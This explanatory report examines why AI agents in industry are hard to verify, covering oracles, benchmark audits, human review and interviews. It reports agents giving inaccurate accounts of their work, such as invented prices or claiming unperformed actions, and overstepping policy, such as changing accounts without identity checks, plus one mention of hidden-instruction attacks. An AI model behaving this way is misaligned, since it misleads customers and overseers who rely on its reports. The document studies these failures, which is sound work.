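# Why AI agents in industry are hard to verify: plausible outputs, run-to-run variation, confidentiality and weak observability

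## What it means to verify an AI agent at work

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop. It plans a step, calls a software tool, reads the result and continues until it judges the task done. Companies now give agents jobs that used to take an employee hours or days, such as reviewing code, assessing risks, handling insurance claims and tracing faults. Someone then has to decide whether to rely on the result. For ordinary software, engineers have an established way to decide: they write down what the program must do, test it against that description and file the evidence. This approach only partly carries over to agents, in part because of the models themselves and in part because of what companies write down, are allowed to share and record.

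### An agent that drafts a hazard table

In an invented example, a company that makes car brakes has several thousand failure reports from workshops and a few hundred internal requirements documents. An engineer asks an agent to read them and draft a table of hazards that lists what can go wrong, in which driving situation, who could get hurt, and how badly, on a scale from S0 (no injury) to S3 (injuries that may well be fatal).

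The model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, sends it the engineer's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to search the failure reports for slow pressure build-up. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The model then requests a requirements document, drafts two rows, searches again, and after perhaps sixty such steps reports that the table is finished. The full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results is the trajectory. The trace is the part of the trajectory that somebody recorded and can inspect afterwards, and it may be much shorter. For example, a log might include every search the agent ran but leave out the reports those searches returned.

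Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, covers two consequences of this construction. First, anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the scaffold together, so a result for one combination may not hold for another. Second, an agent's closing message is separate from what the agent brought about. A booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, if the brake supplier's table ends with the words "all reports reviewed", a tester has to check the trajectory to see whether the agent opened them all.

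Carmakers and their suppliers do this kind of work in practice under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the driver or others can still avert the harm). A lookup table turns the three ratings into a safety integrity level from A to D, or a class below A called QM, and the level determines how strict the later safety requirements are. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 such cases from industrial projects, all about unintended drive force, and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them. The models answered a prompt without an agent loop.

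Given three worked examples in the prompt, all nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 at naming the people at risk. They did worse on the ratings, which Wu and colleagues scored by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts rare classes as much as common ones and has a maximum of 1. The best model reached 0.514 for severity and 0.261 for the integrity level. A few hand-written rules about speed, weather and road type scored 0.444 and 0.171, and beat 12 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on severity.

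In one of their error cases, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h before a junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The model matched the experts on exposure and severity but rated the situation as hard to control, while the experts, who took the distance into account, had rated it as easy. That one rating moved the level from B to D. Such errors are hard to spot because a row with a wrong rating looks just like a correct one. This mistake would cost the company money, but mistakes in the other direction are worse, and they were common. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models put 41.0% of the cases that experts had placed at levels A to C into QM, against 14.9% when it didn't.

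### Verification, validation, qualification and oracles

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. NASA's systems engineering handbook defines verification as proof that a product conforms to its requirements. Validation checks that the product does what the customer intended, in the environment where the customer will use it. The hazard table would pass verification if, for example, every report from the last five years had fed into some row and every rating followed the definitions in the standard. It could still fail validation if nobody had thought to require that it cover cars towing trailers, because it could then meet all its requirements and still leave out a way for people to get hurt.

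Qualification is documented evidence, accepted by a company or a regulator, that a tool may be relied on for a given use. *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (2011) pointed out that safety standards had no common approach to it. For agents, the most important issue is how long the evidence stays valid. NASA verifies and qualifies a design once, however many units it builds, provided the design does not change. Similarly, a software tool's qualification holds only while its version does not change. According to *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a code generator based on a large pretrained model would need the strictest category of qualification because its code might contain bugs, and every new version would have to repeat the long and expensive process.

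All of these checks need some way of telling right from wrong. Software testers call it an oracle: any procedure that decides whether an output is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, give the idea a precise form. Let *a* be a test, meaning something done to the system together with the response. Let *G*(*a*) be true when the response really is correct, and let *D*(*a*) be true when the oracle accepts it. Then:

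- the oracle is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), so that whatever it accepts is correct;
- the oracle is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), so that it accepts everything that is correct.

In general, no oracle is both sound and complete. The brake supplier could easily write a script to check that each severity lies between S0 and S3, that each integrity level agrees with the lookup table and that each cited report exists. The script would be complete because it would accept every correct table, but it would also accept a table in which half the severities are wrong. It is a partial oracle because it detects only some errors. Where no automatic oracle will do, Barr and colleagues describe the last resort as a person who knows the informal expectations and norms of the field. People are not *G* either. The two safety engineers who independently reviewed each case for Wu and colleagues agreed on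 about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague had to settle the rest.

### How an agent differs from a program with a fixed specification

In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) distinguish a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to check an answer. The sentence "solve *x*³ − *x* = 0" serves as both, because anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. "What is the longest river in the world?" is equally clear, but a person who does not know the answer cannot tell from the question that "Mississippi" is wrong.

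With a conventional program, a developer turns the statement specification into code, and testers check the code against a solution specification, usually a set of inputs with their expected outputs. With a language model, the task description and the input go into one prompt, and nobody writes a program in between. This is what makes language models attractive, but it also means that nobody had to work out what would count as a correct result. The engineer's request for the hazard table is clear, but it provides no way to check the severity in row 14.

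Stoica and colleagues show that the randomness of language models is a separate problem from vague specifications. A precise specification can describe a random system. In the standard model of a queue with a single server, where customers arrive at an average rate λ and the server handles them at an average rate μ, the mean time a customer spends in the system is 1/(μ − λ). An engineer can test a real queue against that formula with ordinary statistics, although random variation means the test takes more runs. A missing solution specification is a more serious problem. Even after a thousand runs of the brake agent, nobody could calculate a failure rate, because nobody could say which of the thousand tables had failed.

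*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes the difficulties that agents add for testers. One request may have many acceptable answers, so comparing the output with a stored answer can reject good work. A test can pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody has changed the system. An agent may misread an instruction in its first step and show no sign of it until dozens of steps later, so many failures are visible only in the trajectory. Testers also lack an accepted measure of when they have tested enough. They can count the lines of code that their tests exercised in an ordinary program, but for an agent that count covers the scaffold and misses most of what determines its behaviour, such as which tools the model picks and in what order.

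### What practitioners in twelve companies reported

The most direct evidence of how far these difficulties hold companies back comes from interviews. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies, seven of which had more than a thousand employees, about the use of language models in software development. They placed each company on a six-level scale by the most advanced practice it had built into its production work, and recorded experiments separately.

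| Level | Practice in production | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Individuals use tools that the organisation does not provide | 0 |
| 1 | The organisation provides AI assistants, including light agentic use | 7 |
| 2 | Agents carry out specific, bounded development tasks | 4 |
| 3 | Agents under human direction delegate subtasks across phases of development | 1 |
| 4 | Agents generate complete software from a high-level intention | 0 |
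| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and regenerate software on their own | 0 |

At Level 1, two participants said that for complex or niche tasks it was quicker to write the code themselves than to check generated code line by line. At Level 2, the agents drafted documentation, analysed proposed code changes and looked for the causes of faults, and in every case their output passed through people, tests or other safeguards before further use. No participant described an agent that completed a whole development stage by itself. The Level 3 company had the easiest conditions, with a single cloud platform and little old software, but people there still had to judge whether the output meant what it should.

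Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues group the obstacles into four barriers. The first is context, because the relevant knowledge is scattered across code, requirements, architecture documents and regulations, and there is more of it than a model can use at once. The second is proprietary content, such as in-house programming languages and protocols that rarely appear in models' training data. The third is non-determinism. A tool can behave differently with the same input and configuration, which makes it hard to state the limits of its behaviour, as qualification requires. The fourth is confidentiality, which keeps data on the premises and often forces a company to use a smaller local model that performs less well.

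In four of the companies, experiments had gone further than production use. The most informative case is a safety-regulated company at Level 2, whose system closely resembles the invented brake agent. Several agents broke malfunction scenarios into parts, assessed severity and produced a table of requirements. A person evaluated only the final result, to avoid biasing the earlier steps. The pipeline stayed an experiment because safety-related use required documented limits on the tool's behaviour, which the company could not supply. One participant said, "you need to know what are the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool". The company also ran layers of static analysis and tests on generated code. These reduced the errors that such tools can detect, but did not establish whether the code did what the engineers intended and the regulations required.

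The paper attributes the gap between what agents can do in trials and what companies put into production to two conditions. Information asymmetry means that the agent lacks some of the context that determines whether its output is appropriate. Qualification absence means that people can judge the output, but no automatic method can do so at scale when the criteria can't be checked by running code, tests or fixed rules. Each condition makes the other worse, because an automatic judge would need the same scattered knowledge that the agent lacks, and even an agent with all of that knowledge would still have to show that it had used it correctly.

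This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The authors relied on what participants told them and did not observe the work. They recruited through professional networks, which favoured people already interested in AI, and four of the large companies had one participant each. Companies belonging to Software Center, a partnership between Swedish universities and industry, paid for part of the research. The counts in the table therefore describe these twelve companies and are not an estimate for industry as a whole. The causal claim is even weaker, because a practitioner who says that non-determinism keeps an agent out of production is giving an opinion about a decision that depends on many factors.

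Other work supports the same conclusion but does not settle it. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviewed 92 studies of agents in software development. Only 13 took place in an industrial setting, and agents had got furthest in phases such as testing and operations, where output can be checked with test results, compilers and logs. The review is by the same three researchers as the work above, though, and academics may also favour such tasks because they are easy to score. For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) held group interviews with ten senior experts from four companies, again with some funding from Software Center. These experts also reported outputs that vary between runs and missing routes to certification, but they mentioned fear for jobs, doubts about who owns generated code, and productivity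 targets that discourage experiments as well. Verification is probably one of several things that slow adoption, and in safety-regulated work it seems to be the one that better management cannot remove.

### The argument for relying on an agent

Suppose the brake supplier's safety manager has tried the agent on fifty old projects, liked the results, and now wants to use its next table without redoing the work. The manager's reasoning depends on six premises.

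1. **Some test separates correct output from merely plausible output.** Otherwise the fifty good results show only that the tables read well.
2. **Behaviour seen in testing will recur.** An agent that rated a hazard S3 on Monday must not rate it S1 on Thursday from the same reports.
3. **The system tested is the system in use.** Changes to prompts, models or tool interfaces can all alter behaviour that a company had already accepted, as Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, stress in a survey of 355 papers.
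4. **The agent and its checkers may see the data and the model they need.** A carmaker may forbid the supplier to send crash data to an outside model, and the model's vendor may not let the supplier inspect the model.
5. **They can take in the relevant information at once.** A hazard may show up only when someone reads a workshop report from one year next to a requirement from another.
6. **The record shows what was done.** Without it, nobody can tell a report that the agent read and dismissed from a report that it never opened.

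How much each premise matters depends on what the company does with the output. If an engineer works out every row again from the sources, it does not matter whether the agent will behave the same way next month or whether the vendor replaced the model overnight, because the engineer is relying on their own check. But the company then saves little, which was the two Level 1 participants' complaint about generated code. The savings come from checking some tables and trusting the others, and that trust is only as sound as the assumption that the unchecked tables come from the same system behaving in the same way. The premises also hold by degrees. A test that catches nine in ten wrong severities may be ample for an internal first draft but far too weak for a document that the design of a brake depends on.

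## Plausible output and correct output

The brake supplier's safety manager needs a test that separates correct output from output that only looks correct. An output is plausible if a competent reader would accept it on its face, and correct if it meets the requirements of the task. Suppose one row of the agent's table describes brake pressure that builds up late while the car follows another at motorway speed, and rates the severity S1, meaning light or moderate injuries. The row is grammatical and uses the vocabulary of the trade. It is plausible, because an engineer skimming forty such rows would probably let it through. It also passes the format-checking script, because S1 is a permitted value. But the severity rating is wrong, because a collision at that speed can kill people.

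Correct output can also look wrong. For example, a row that rates a slow parking manoeuvre S3 may seem absurd until the reader finds the workshop report about a pedestrian behind the car.

When a colleague writes the table, polish is some evidence of quality, because people who know the vocabulary and cite the right documents have usually read those documents. Polish is much weaker evidence when a language model writes the table, because of how developers train these models.

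### Why a model's errors resemble good work

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of mostly human text. For a text with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, training lowers the loss

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

so the model improves by giving a higher probability to whatever the human author wrote next. In a hazard table nearly all the tokens follow from the form, such as the column headings, the standard phrases and the letter S. The engineer's judgement may sit in the single digit after that letter. A model that has mastered the form and guesses the digit has almost as low a loss as one that works the digit out.

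Developers then commonly train the model on human approval. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a score *r* so that the predicted chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Further training pushes the model towards answers with high scores. Errors that raters notice lower the score, so training makes them rarer. It doesn't discourage errors that raters overlook, and these can even raise the score if they make the answer more convincing. Training on approval may well reduce the total number of errors, but those that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. Training on tasks with automatic tests has the same weakness for errors that the tests miss.

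This reasoning concerns which errors survive. It gives no figure for how many there are, and only measurement can supply one.

### The oracle problem

Software testers met the same difficulty long before language models. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if deciding whether its output is correct is too hard in practice. Such programs include those written to find an answer nobody knows and those that produce too much output to check in full. The brake agent fits both descriptions. The supplier does not already have the table it wants, and its staff cannot reread several thousand failure reports to check the agent's version.

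Weyuker also observed that a tester can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. A tester can tell that a program is wrong if it puts a large corporation's total assets at $300, but may not know whether a figure in the right range is correct.

Barr and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour the oracle problem. They sort oracles by their source of information about correct behaviour. Some use a formal specification, and some use other material, such as an earlier version of the program. Others check for behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash.

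The tools that companies already run on code are all partial oracles, meaning that they detect only some errors. Suppose a coding agent has to write a function for a car's stopping distance, which is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) for speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*. The agent writes *v*²/(2*a*) and leaves out the distance the car covers before the driver reacts. A compiler accepts the function because the code follows the rules of the programming language and its types are correct. Static analysis, which examines code for known kinds of defect without running it, finds nothing either. The function also passes a unit test if the test sets *t* to zero. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, the function returns 25 metres, but the car needs 45.

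Running more of these tools catches more errors, but only the kinds that someone has written a tool or test to detect. Tests can also reject correct programs, for example by requiring the exact wording of an error message that the request never mentioned. Coding benchmarks provide the best measurements of both failures, accepting incorrect programs and rejecting correct ones.

### Code changes that pass the tests

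SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks drawn from real problem reports in open-source projects. The agent receives a project's code and a report, and writes a patch, which is a change to the code. The patch counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests taken from the original human fix. To find out how well passing these tests indicates an acceptable patch, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Maintainers are the people who decide what goes into a project. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a given patch. The tests had passed 265 of the 296 patches.

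METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so a maintainer's decision is itself a noisy measure of whether a patch should be merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model with 34% acceptance scores 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the models' patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points higher with the automatic tests than with the maintainers.

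Maintainers could reject a patch because it did not fix the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Code rejected for the last reason may work perfectly, so these results do not mean that half the patches were wrong. But the rejections were about more than finishing touches. When METR counted as accepted every test-passing patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to acceptance, the scores were still roughly half of those from the tests.

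METR's agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. METR therefore draws no conclusion about what the models are capable of, and thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems. This is a fair defence of the agents, but the patches still passed the tests despite their problems. A chance to revise helps only if somebody notices that a patch needs it, and a company that relied on the tests alone would have accepted these patches as they stood.

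The tests also reject good work. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for tests that require something the task never states. In one task, the bug report describes a date-selection widget that crashes when it receives an enormous year. The hidden test requires the repaired code to return the exact string "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values fails this test, even though it stops the crash and matches how the widget treats other invalid dates.

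Aggarwal and Hu had two language models read each task with its tests and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. On tasks that human reviewers had classified, the models flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Across SWE-bench Verified, the models flagged 23% of the tasks. The 30 best entries on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. A model then loosened the flagged requirements, and the researchers reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself. With the loosened requirements, 61% of these patches passed.

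Some of those passes don't show that the original tests were too strict, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened tests in the same way on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of rejected patches that were correct. METR found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. Maintainers reviewed failed patches from 27 tasks and found a valid one in only one task. The sample was small, though, and the maintainers applied a stricter standard, which was whether they would merge the patch. A patch that fixes the reported problem but fails a test because it doesn't match an arbitrary string may still not be good enough to merge.

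The same benchmark often contains both weak tests and overly strict ones. Aggarwal and Hu cite work in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches from top entries that the original tests had accepted. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken, with overly strict tests among the main causes. The engineers also judged that in 9.4% of the tasks the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. It says the problems arose because developers had written the tests to confirm one particular change. Many of the tests in a company's own code were written for the same purpose.

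One response is to turn the maintainers' expectations into tests. The coding company Cognition did this for its benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), for which more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task on projects they maintain. They wrote a weighted list of criteria, and a solution that fails any criterion marked as blocking scores zero. One group of criteria covers thoroughness. If a request points out a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent fixes both. An agent that fixes only the first has fulfilled the request, and its patch would look fine to anyone who did not open the neighbouring file.

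When Cognition launched the benchmark in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest among the models it tested, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. On the previous version, which had smaller tasks and fewer blocking criteria, the three had scored 54.6%, 53.3% and 47.6%. Each score is the average share of the weighted criteria met, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Cognition also sells a coding agent, and there is little outside confirmation of its results. *FrontierCode 1.1*, an entry on the previous version by Epoch AI, a research group that reviews benchmarks, is labelled "Not enough info".

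Cognition reports that in 80% of the benchmark's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project had accepted. Closer review often found subtle cases that the accepted change had missed, and one accepted change contained a security hole. So expert acceptance does not guarantee correctness either. It is also hard to reproduce, since a working week of expert time per task is reasonable for a benchmark but impossible for routine output.

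### Right result, wrong procedure

An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. In the τ-bench benchmark, an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent has tools for looking up and changing records, and a written policy on matters such as refunds. The benchmark's main check compares the final database with the one the task should have produced.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) added conditions on how the agent reaches the outcome. Each run gets a 1 if the benchmark counts it as a success and a 0 if not. A language model used as a grader then gives the run six more scores of 1 or 0. Four of them cover whether the agent obeyed the policy, described the policy accurately, did what it claimed to have done, and reported data as the tools had returned them. The other two cover whether it respected the customer's wishes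 and answered the customer's questions. The stricter score is the product of all seven, so one breach turns a success into a failure. Cao and colleagues call such a run a corrupt success.

| Model | Domain | Successful runs | Successful runs without a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% |
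| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. In the shop domain, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the ordinary measure but lower on the strict one. Some of its successful runs gave the customer invented prices or flight details, even though the database ended up correct.

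Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline domain themselves and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. This check supports the breaches the judge reported but doesn't measure how many it missed. The product also treats every breach alike, so a wrong remark about baggage rules counts as much as a refund that the policy forbids.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts checkable rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to compare the trace with them. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, it found that 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score (83%) broke at least one rule. The violations differ in severity. In one run, a customer with seven reservations asked the agent to cancel two that clashed with others. The agent cancelled the right two but remarked that the itinerary now made more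 sense, which broke a rule against subjective comments. It also did not look the bookings up again to confirm the cancellations, which is more serious because a tool call can fail without an error message.

Most of the breaches were trivial. Of the 723 that AgentPex counted in that model's runs, 449 consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. The 83% is therefore a poor measure of danger. It is more worrying that in seven instances the model o4-mini went on to change accounts without checking the customer's identity.

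*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) reports a far more reassuring result on the airline part of τ²-bench. A fixed program compared each successful run with written rules about which tool calls the policy permits. Without any safeguard, 10 of 189 successful runs (about 5%) contained a violation. When a gate blocked forbidden calls as they happened, 1 of 152 did (about 0.7%). Yu's explanation is that a forbidden change to a record usually also leaves the database in the wrong state, which the ordinary check already catches.

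These studies disagree less than their percentages suggest, because they count different things. Yu's rules cover what the agent does to the records. Cao and colleagues also count what the agent tells the customer, and Sharma and colleagues count rules of style as well. Neither what the agent tells the customer nor its style changes the database. Even for actions, Yu's high figure does not hold everywhere. When another model ran the same benchmark without a gate, 17 of its 98 successes broke a rule. On AgentDojo, where hidden instructions in the data try to mislead the agent, 71 of 570 successes broke a rule, although in 26 of those 71 the rules had wrongly forbidden what the user wanted. An end-state check can replace a check of the procedure only where breaking the rule would change the end state.

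### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Many tasks that companies would like to hand over to agents, such as analysing risks or explaining a fall in sales, have no recorded right answer to check against, so a reviewer can only judge whether the work is sound. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested how much a reviewer can settle this way. The researchers gave agents real datasets and four disputed questions, such as whether immigration lowers public support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. A short paragraph in each agent's instructions assigned it a belief from one side of the dispute. The researchers told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any of them to reach a particular result.

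Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred as its report. With 20 agents for each side of each question, this produced 160 reports. Agents with opposite beliefs drew systematically different and often opposite conclusions. On immigration, the average gap between the two sides' estimates was 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human research teams with opposing views who worked on the same data.

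The reports nevertheless looked sound. A reviewing agent found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160, or 86%. Three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field assessed a sample of 40 without knowing that agents had written them, and 31 got a pass from at least two of the three. The reviewers worked from a structured summary of each analysis, with about as much detail as a published paper gives.

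The gap remained when Miao and colleagues fixed in advance which quantity every agent had to estimate, so it wasn't only due to agents legitimately measuring different things. It also remained, at 0.008, when they shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and attitudes. Any effect in the shuffled data was spurious, yet the agents still found effects that suited their assigned beliefs.

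According to the logs, the two camps got nearly identical results in the first round. When an early model showed a negative association, an agent with the anti-immigration belief treated it as a finding, while one with the opposite belief attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. Each step is defensible by itself. The camps drifted apart over the ten rounds, and at the end each agent tended to choose a report that favoured its side. The final report gives the reader one reasonable analysis and leaves out the other 99.

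The researchers induced the disagreement by assigning beliefs to the agents. A company is unlikely to tell its agent to oppose immigration, but it might well ask for "the evidence that the new valve is safe". Such a request could have a similar effect, though Miao and colleagues did not test this. They propose having agents run many defensible analyses and calculating the m-value, which is the share of analyses that would support a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. At about 15 minutes and $1.68 per analysis, this is affordable for a question that matters. However, the m-value only shows whether a conclusion is unusual among the alternatives, so it would not reveal a mistake that all the analyses share.

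### Ordinary office work, graded by hand

Epoch AI tested current models on its own staff's work, which is a more typical mixture of tasks than the code, bookings and regressions that are convenient to study. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which people graded by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. In the October 2026 round, six models were given 11 tasks, and the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

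In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a November test that included newer models. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 finished 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On the research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss which findings mattered. A reader who did not know the subject could easily overlook these faults. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect of a contractor on a data centre analysis, so the shortfall varies with the task.

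With so few tasks from one organisation, the choice of tasks could explain much of a 17-point gap between two models. Chance is a less likely explanation for the failure of all six models to reach the standard. Epoch's staff could act as the oracle when grading because they know what a finished piece of their own work should contain. A company that gives an agent work outside its staff's expertise has nobody who can judge the output this way.

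### When checking the end state is enough

A company can safely ignore how an agent worked if the requirement concerns only the end state and the check covers all of it. Suppose the brake supplier has an agent convert its failure reports to a new file format. A script can convert the new files back and compare every field with the original. If they all match, the agent's method doesn't matter. Similarly, a machine-checked proof of the right statement is valid however anyone found it. A complete check also covers whatever should have stayed the same. For the customer with seven reservations, it must confirm that the two clashing bookings are gone, that the other five are untouched and that the refund is correct.

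Checking the final state of the database can miss broken rules of conduct, because many of these rules guard against situations that a test does not contain. If an agent skips the identity check but the caller is the account holder, the database still ends up correct. The agent would pass a thousand tests with honest customers but let the first impostor through. A company that needs the rule obeyed has to look for the identity check in the trace, or have software block account changes until the check is done. It also has to check what the agent tells people, since a customer may act on a wrong refund date long before anyone compares it with the records.

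Passing tests are a reasonable basis for accepting code when a missed error would do little harm and be easy to undo, as in an internal script that its author can restore within minutes. They are a poor basis when the request leaves much unstated or when other people will have to maintain the code.

The severity column of the hazard table is the hardest case to check, because the table is itself the end state and contains nothing to compare the ratings with. To decide whether S1 is right for the motorway row, an engineer has to go back to the crash reports, including those the agent left out. A useful format would therefore list the reports that support each rating and any that suggest a different one.

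## Human reviewers, model judges and formal proofs as checks

When no test can settle whether an agent's output is correct, most companies rely on people to check it. A company can also have another language model check it or, for some software, state the requirement in a formal language and demand a proof that the code meets it.

### What companies do in practice

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) give the broadest account in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and analysed the 86 responses about systems at either stage.

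Of the 31 people who answered the survey's question about how they check an agent's output, 74% said that people check it, 52% used a model judge (a language model that grades another model's work) and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose more than one method, and 12 of the 16 who used a model judge also had people check. With so few respondents, sampling error alone could move the 74% by about 15 percentage points either way.

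Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set (tasks with known correct outputs). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials of one version against another. Building a benchmark set can take months of expert labelling in a regulated field, and a set made for one client may not suit the next. Feedback from real use can come late. One team, whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, learned of errors only through financial losses or delays for patients.

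Teams made up for weak checks by limiting how long their agents ran before a person intervened. Of 60 survey respondents, 68% said their agent runs for about ten steps or fewer, and 47% said fewer than five. The invented brake agent would have been unusual because it runs for sixty steps.

Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks, and models have improved a great deal since 2025, so these shares may not hold for teams today. The teams said they relied on people because most of their tasks had no quick automatic signal of success, unlike code, which can be compiled and tested within minutes. That reason is less dated, because a better model does not supply such a signal.

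### How many errors experts catch

Human review is only as reliable as the reviewers' ability to spot errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this ability with a system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the system's score and reasoning for each quality and recorded how far they agreed. The researchers had replaced some of the system's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale. In 26 of these cases, the video alone was enough to expose the error. The instructions said the system could be wrong but did not mention planted errors.

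The raters disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with the correct ones 10% of the time. They caught larger errors more often, disagreeing with 29% of scores that were two points off and 55% of scores that were four points off.

These were wrong opinions about videos, not errors in an agent's work, and the raters' scores agreed only moderately with one another, so the rates won't carry over exactly to safety engineers. If the brake supplier had 1,000 table rows, 100 of them wrong, reviewers who performed like these raters would flag 44 of the wrong rows and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 866 rows that passed, 56 would be wrong. Review would lower the error rate from 10% to 6.5% among the rows that passed, and two thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

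A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers lack the same knowledge. In a video on cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. An automatic system flagged the error, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they didn't know enough to judge it.

### When output grows faster than review

Dong and colleagues paid raters to look carefully at a dozen videos. Reviewers in a company have other work, and agents can produce more than the reviewers can read.

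He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The unit of output was the pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is added to the codebase. By April 2026, pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

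| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. It seems that reviewers had a fixed amount of careful attention to give and approved the extra changes without it.

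The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. This is evidence against a collapse in quality, but He and colleagues point out that reverts miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code is to maintain. The result also comes from a single company that pushed AI unusually hard. The evidence from open-source AI projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human review was typically about 8 percentage points less common for changes with traces of AI than for other changes, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

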